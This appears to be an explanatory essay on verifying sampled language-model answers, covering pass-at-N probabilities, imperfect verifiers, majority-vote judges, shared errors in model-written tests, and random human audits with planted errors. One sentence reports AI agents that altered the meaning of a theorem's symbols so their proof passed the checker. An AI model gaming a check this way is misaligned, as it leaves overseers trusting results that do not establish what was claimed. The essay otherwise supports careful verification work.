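Suppose a model gives the right answer in 2% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in 30%. Among 500 samples, about 10 will be right and about 150 will share the mistake, so a vote has practically no chance of returning the right answer. A verifier examines each answer separately. It needs only one right answer to find, and the chance that N samples include at least one is:

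1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each sample independently has a 2% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 64% for 50 samples, 87% for 100 and over 99.9% for 500. Extra samples therefore help a verifier even when they make a majority vote more likely to choose the wrong answer.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples from a small Llama model on each of 128 competition-style mathematics problems. At least one sample was right on 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples, and on 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the biggest gain from majority voting or from choosing answers with a scoring model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

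The researchers used an answer key to calculate the 98.44%, so nobody could have obtained that score on problems without one. For programming tasks, however, they could check solutions by running tests. Another model solved 15.9% of a set of real problem reports from GitHub with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it produced at least one solution that passed the project's own tests for 56% of them.

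A correct final answer also doesn't mean that the solution is sound. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), the sets of samples often contained the correct number, even when it appeared too rarely to win a vote. But when reviewers examined some of the selected correct answers without knowing where they came from, only a small fraction had a defensible derivation, though all of them would have passed a check against an answer key.

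Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that few fields have a good verifier. Their examples of fields that do are code with a set of tests, formal proofs, and numerical problems with an answer key. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that a verifier for finished work may not help choose the next step in unfinished work. For example, someone who can run a finished program may not know which of two half-written versions to continue.

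### What a test or a proof establishes

A test shows that a program gives the expected result on the inputs somebody tried. The faulty formula for binary search passed for years because people tried it on short lists. The expected result can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from a larger Llama model on 128 grade-school problems. The model still couldn't reach 100%, because one of the listed answers was incorrect and the verifier rejected the right answer to that problem.

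A formal proof covers every case, including ones that nobody would think to try. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with proof code. (The 42% figure is the share of results with a complete proof.) A computer can check the steps in the code for those roughly 325 papers, even if every mathematician would have expected the result to be false and no other model can reproduce it. The other 400 or so papers need a different kind of check.

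The computer confirms only that the code proves the formal statement in it. A person must still compare that statement with the claim in the paper and check that the code covers the whole argument. The DeepMind agents that changed the meaning of the symbols in a theorem passed their proof checker because the altered theorem was true. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof.

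### Verifiers that make mistakes

Many verifiers are less strict than a proof checker. A language model that grades proofs will accept some wrong ones, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes how such mistakes limit the benefit of repeated sampling. Suppose the model's answers are right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. If the software returns the first answer that the verifier accepts, the chance that this answer is right is:

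pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table uses p = 2% and a verifier that accepts every right answer.

| Share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 17% |

Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept something, but it doesn't improve these percentages. The verifier has to be stricter when the right answer is rarer.

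Asking the verifier several times and taking a majority vote brings back the original problem. By the arithmetic of the jury theorem, a flawed proof that fools a model judge 60% of the time will get past a majority of 101 judgments about 98% of the time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports a test of such votes on solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. With the judge allowed to reject at most 5% of the correct solutions, one model caught 41.4% of the wrong solutions with 16 judgments and 39.7% with 64.

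Similar trouble can arise when a model writes both a program and its tests. Suppose a model usually treats every fourth year as a leap year, although years that end in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 1900 wasn't one. The model writes a program that gives 1900 a 29th of February and a test that requires this date to exist, so the program passes. If one sample in twenty gets the rule right, its program fails the test, and the software throws away the only correct version.

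Tests that repeat a misunderstanding of the task can let many more wrong programs pass. Suppose, as a rough example, that 200 of 1,000 programs are wrong, all the right ones pass, and independent tests catch 90% of the wrong ones. Then 20 wrong programs pass, and about 2.4% of the programs that pass are wrong. Now suppose that half of the 200 mistakes come from misunderstanding the task, and that the tests repeat the misunderstanding. All 100 of those programs pass, along with 10 of the other 100 wrong ones, so about 12% of the programs that pass are wrong.

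Tests from the same model can still catch slips, such as a misspelled name or a loop that stops too early. Catching a misunderstanding requires expected results from another source, such as an old printed calendar in this example. A second model might help, but it could have learned the same mistake.

### Checking a random selection by hand

Where there is no good verifier, a person has to read some of the answers, including some on which the models agree. Mistakes are more frequent where the models disagree, but the unanimous answers can contain more mistakes in total because there are more of them. Suppose models answer 10,000 questions. They are unanimous on 9,000, of which 2% are wrong, and divided on 1,000, where 15% of the majority answers are wrong. Someone who reads only the disputed answers can correct 150 mistakes but will miss the 180 in the unanimous answers. On the law school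 test, both of GPT-5's mistakes were unanimous, so a check of disputed answers would have missed them.

The reader should therefore also check a random selection of the unanimous answers. If a share q of them is wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in n checks is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So a reader who finds no mistakes in such a sample can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For a sample of n answers with no mistakes, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

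| Answers checked | Upper limit if all are right | Upper limit if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

At five minutes per answer, checking 300 answers takes 25 hours and checking 3,000 takes 250. Even the shorter audit takes a lot of work, but it provides information about all 9,000 unanimous answers, which no analysis of the votes could do.

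The limit applies to the whole group and doesn't show that any particular answer is right. With an error rate of just under 1%, nearly 90 of the 9,000 answers would be wrong. If only nine were wrong, an audit of 300 would miss all of them about three times out of four. Undetected errors like these may be acceptable for sorting customer complaints, but not for drug doses.

Shared errors may also be concentrated in one subject. If the 300 answers cover 30 subjects equally, the reader checks only ten in each, and ten right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% in that subject. A supervisor worried about one subject should draw a separate selection from it. A new model or a different kind of question also needs a new audit, because the old selection didn't include its answers.

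All of this assumes that the reader notices mistakes. A tired reader may approve a plausible answer, especially after learning that every model agreed on it, so it is better to hide the votes. A supervisor can measure how often the reader catches mistakes by secretly adding answers known to be wrong. Suppose the reader catches 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%. If the reader then finds no errors in 300 real answers, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.2% instead of 1%. With only 30 planted errors, the reader's true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 65%, which would raise the limit to about 1.5%.

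Planted errors are useful only if they are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Catching an absurd date or a missing paragraph shows that the reader is paying attention, but not that they would notice a misconception several models share. Wrong answers that all the models agreed on in earlier audits are better errors to plant. The supervisor can also plant correct answers that most models rejected, to find out how often the reader rejects an answer just because it is unusual.
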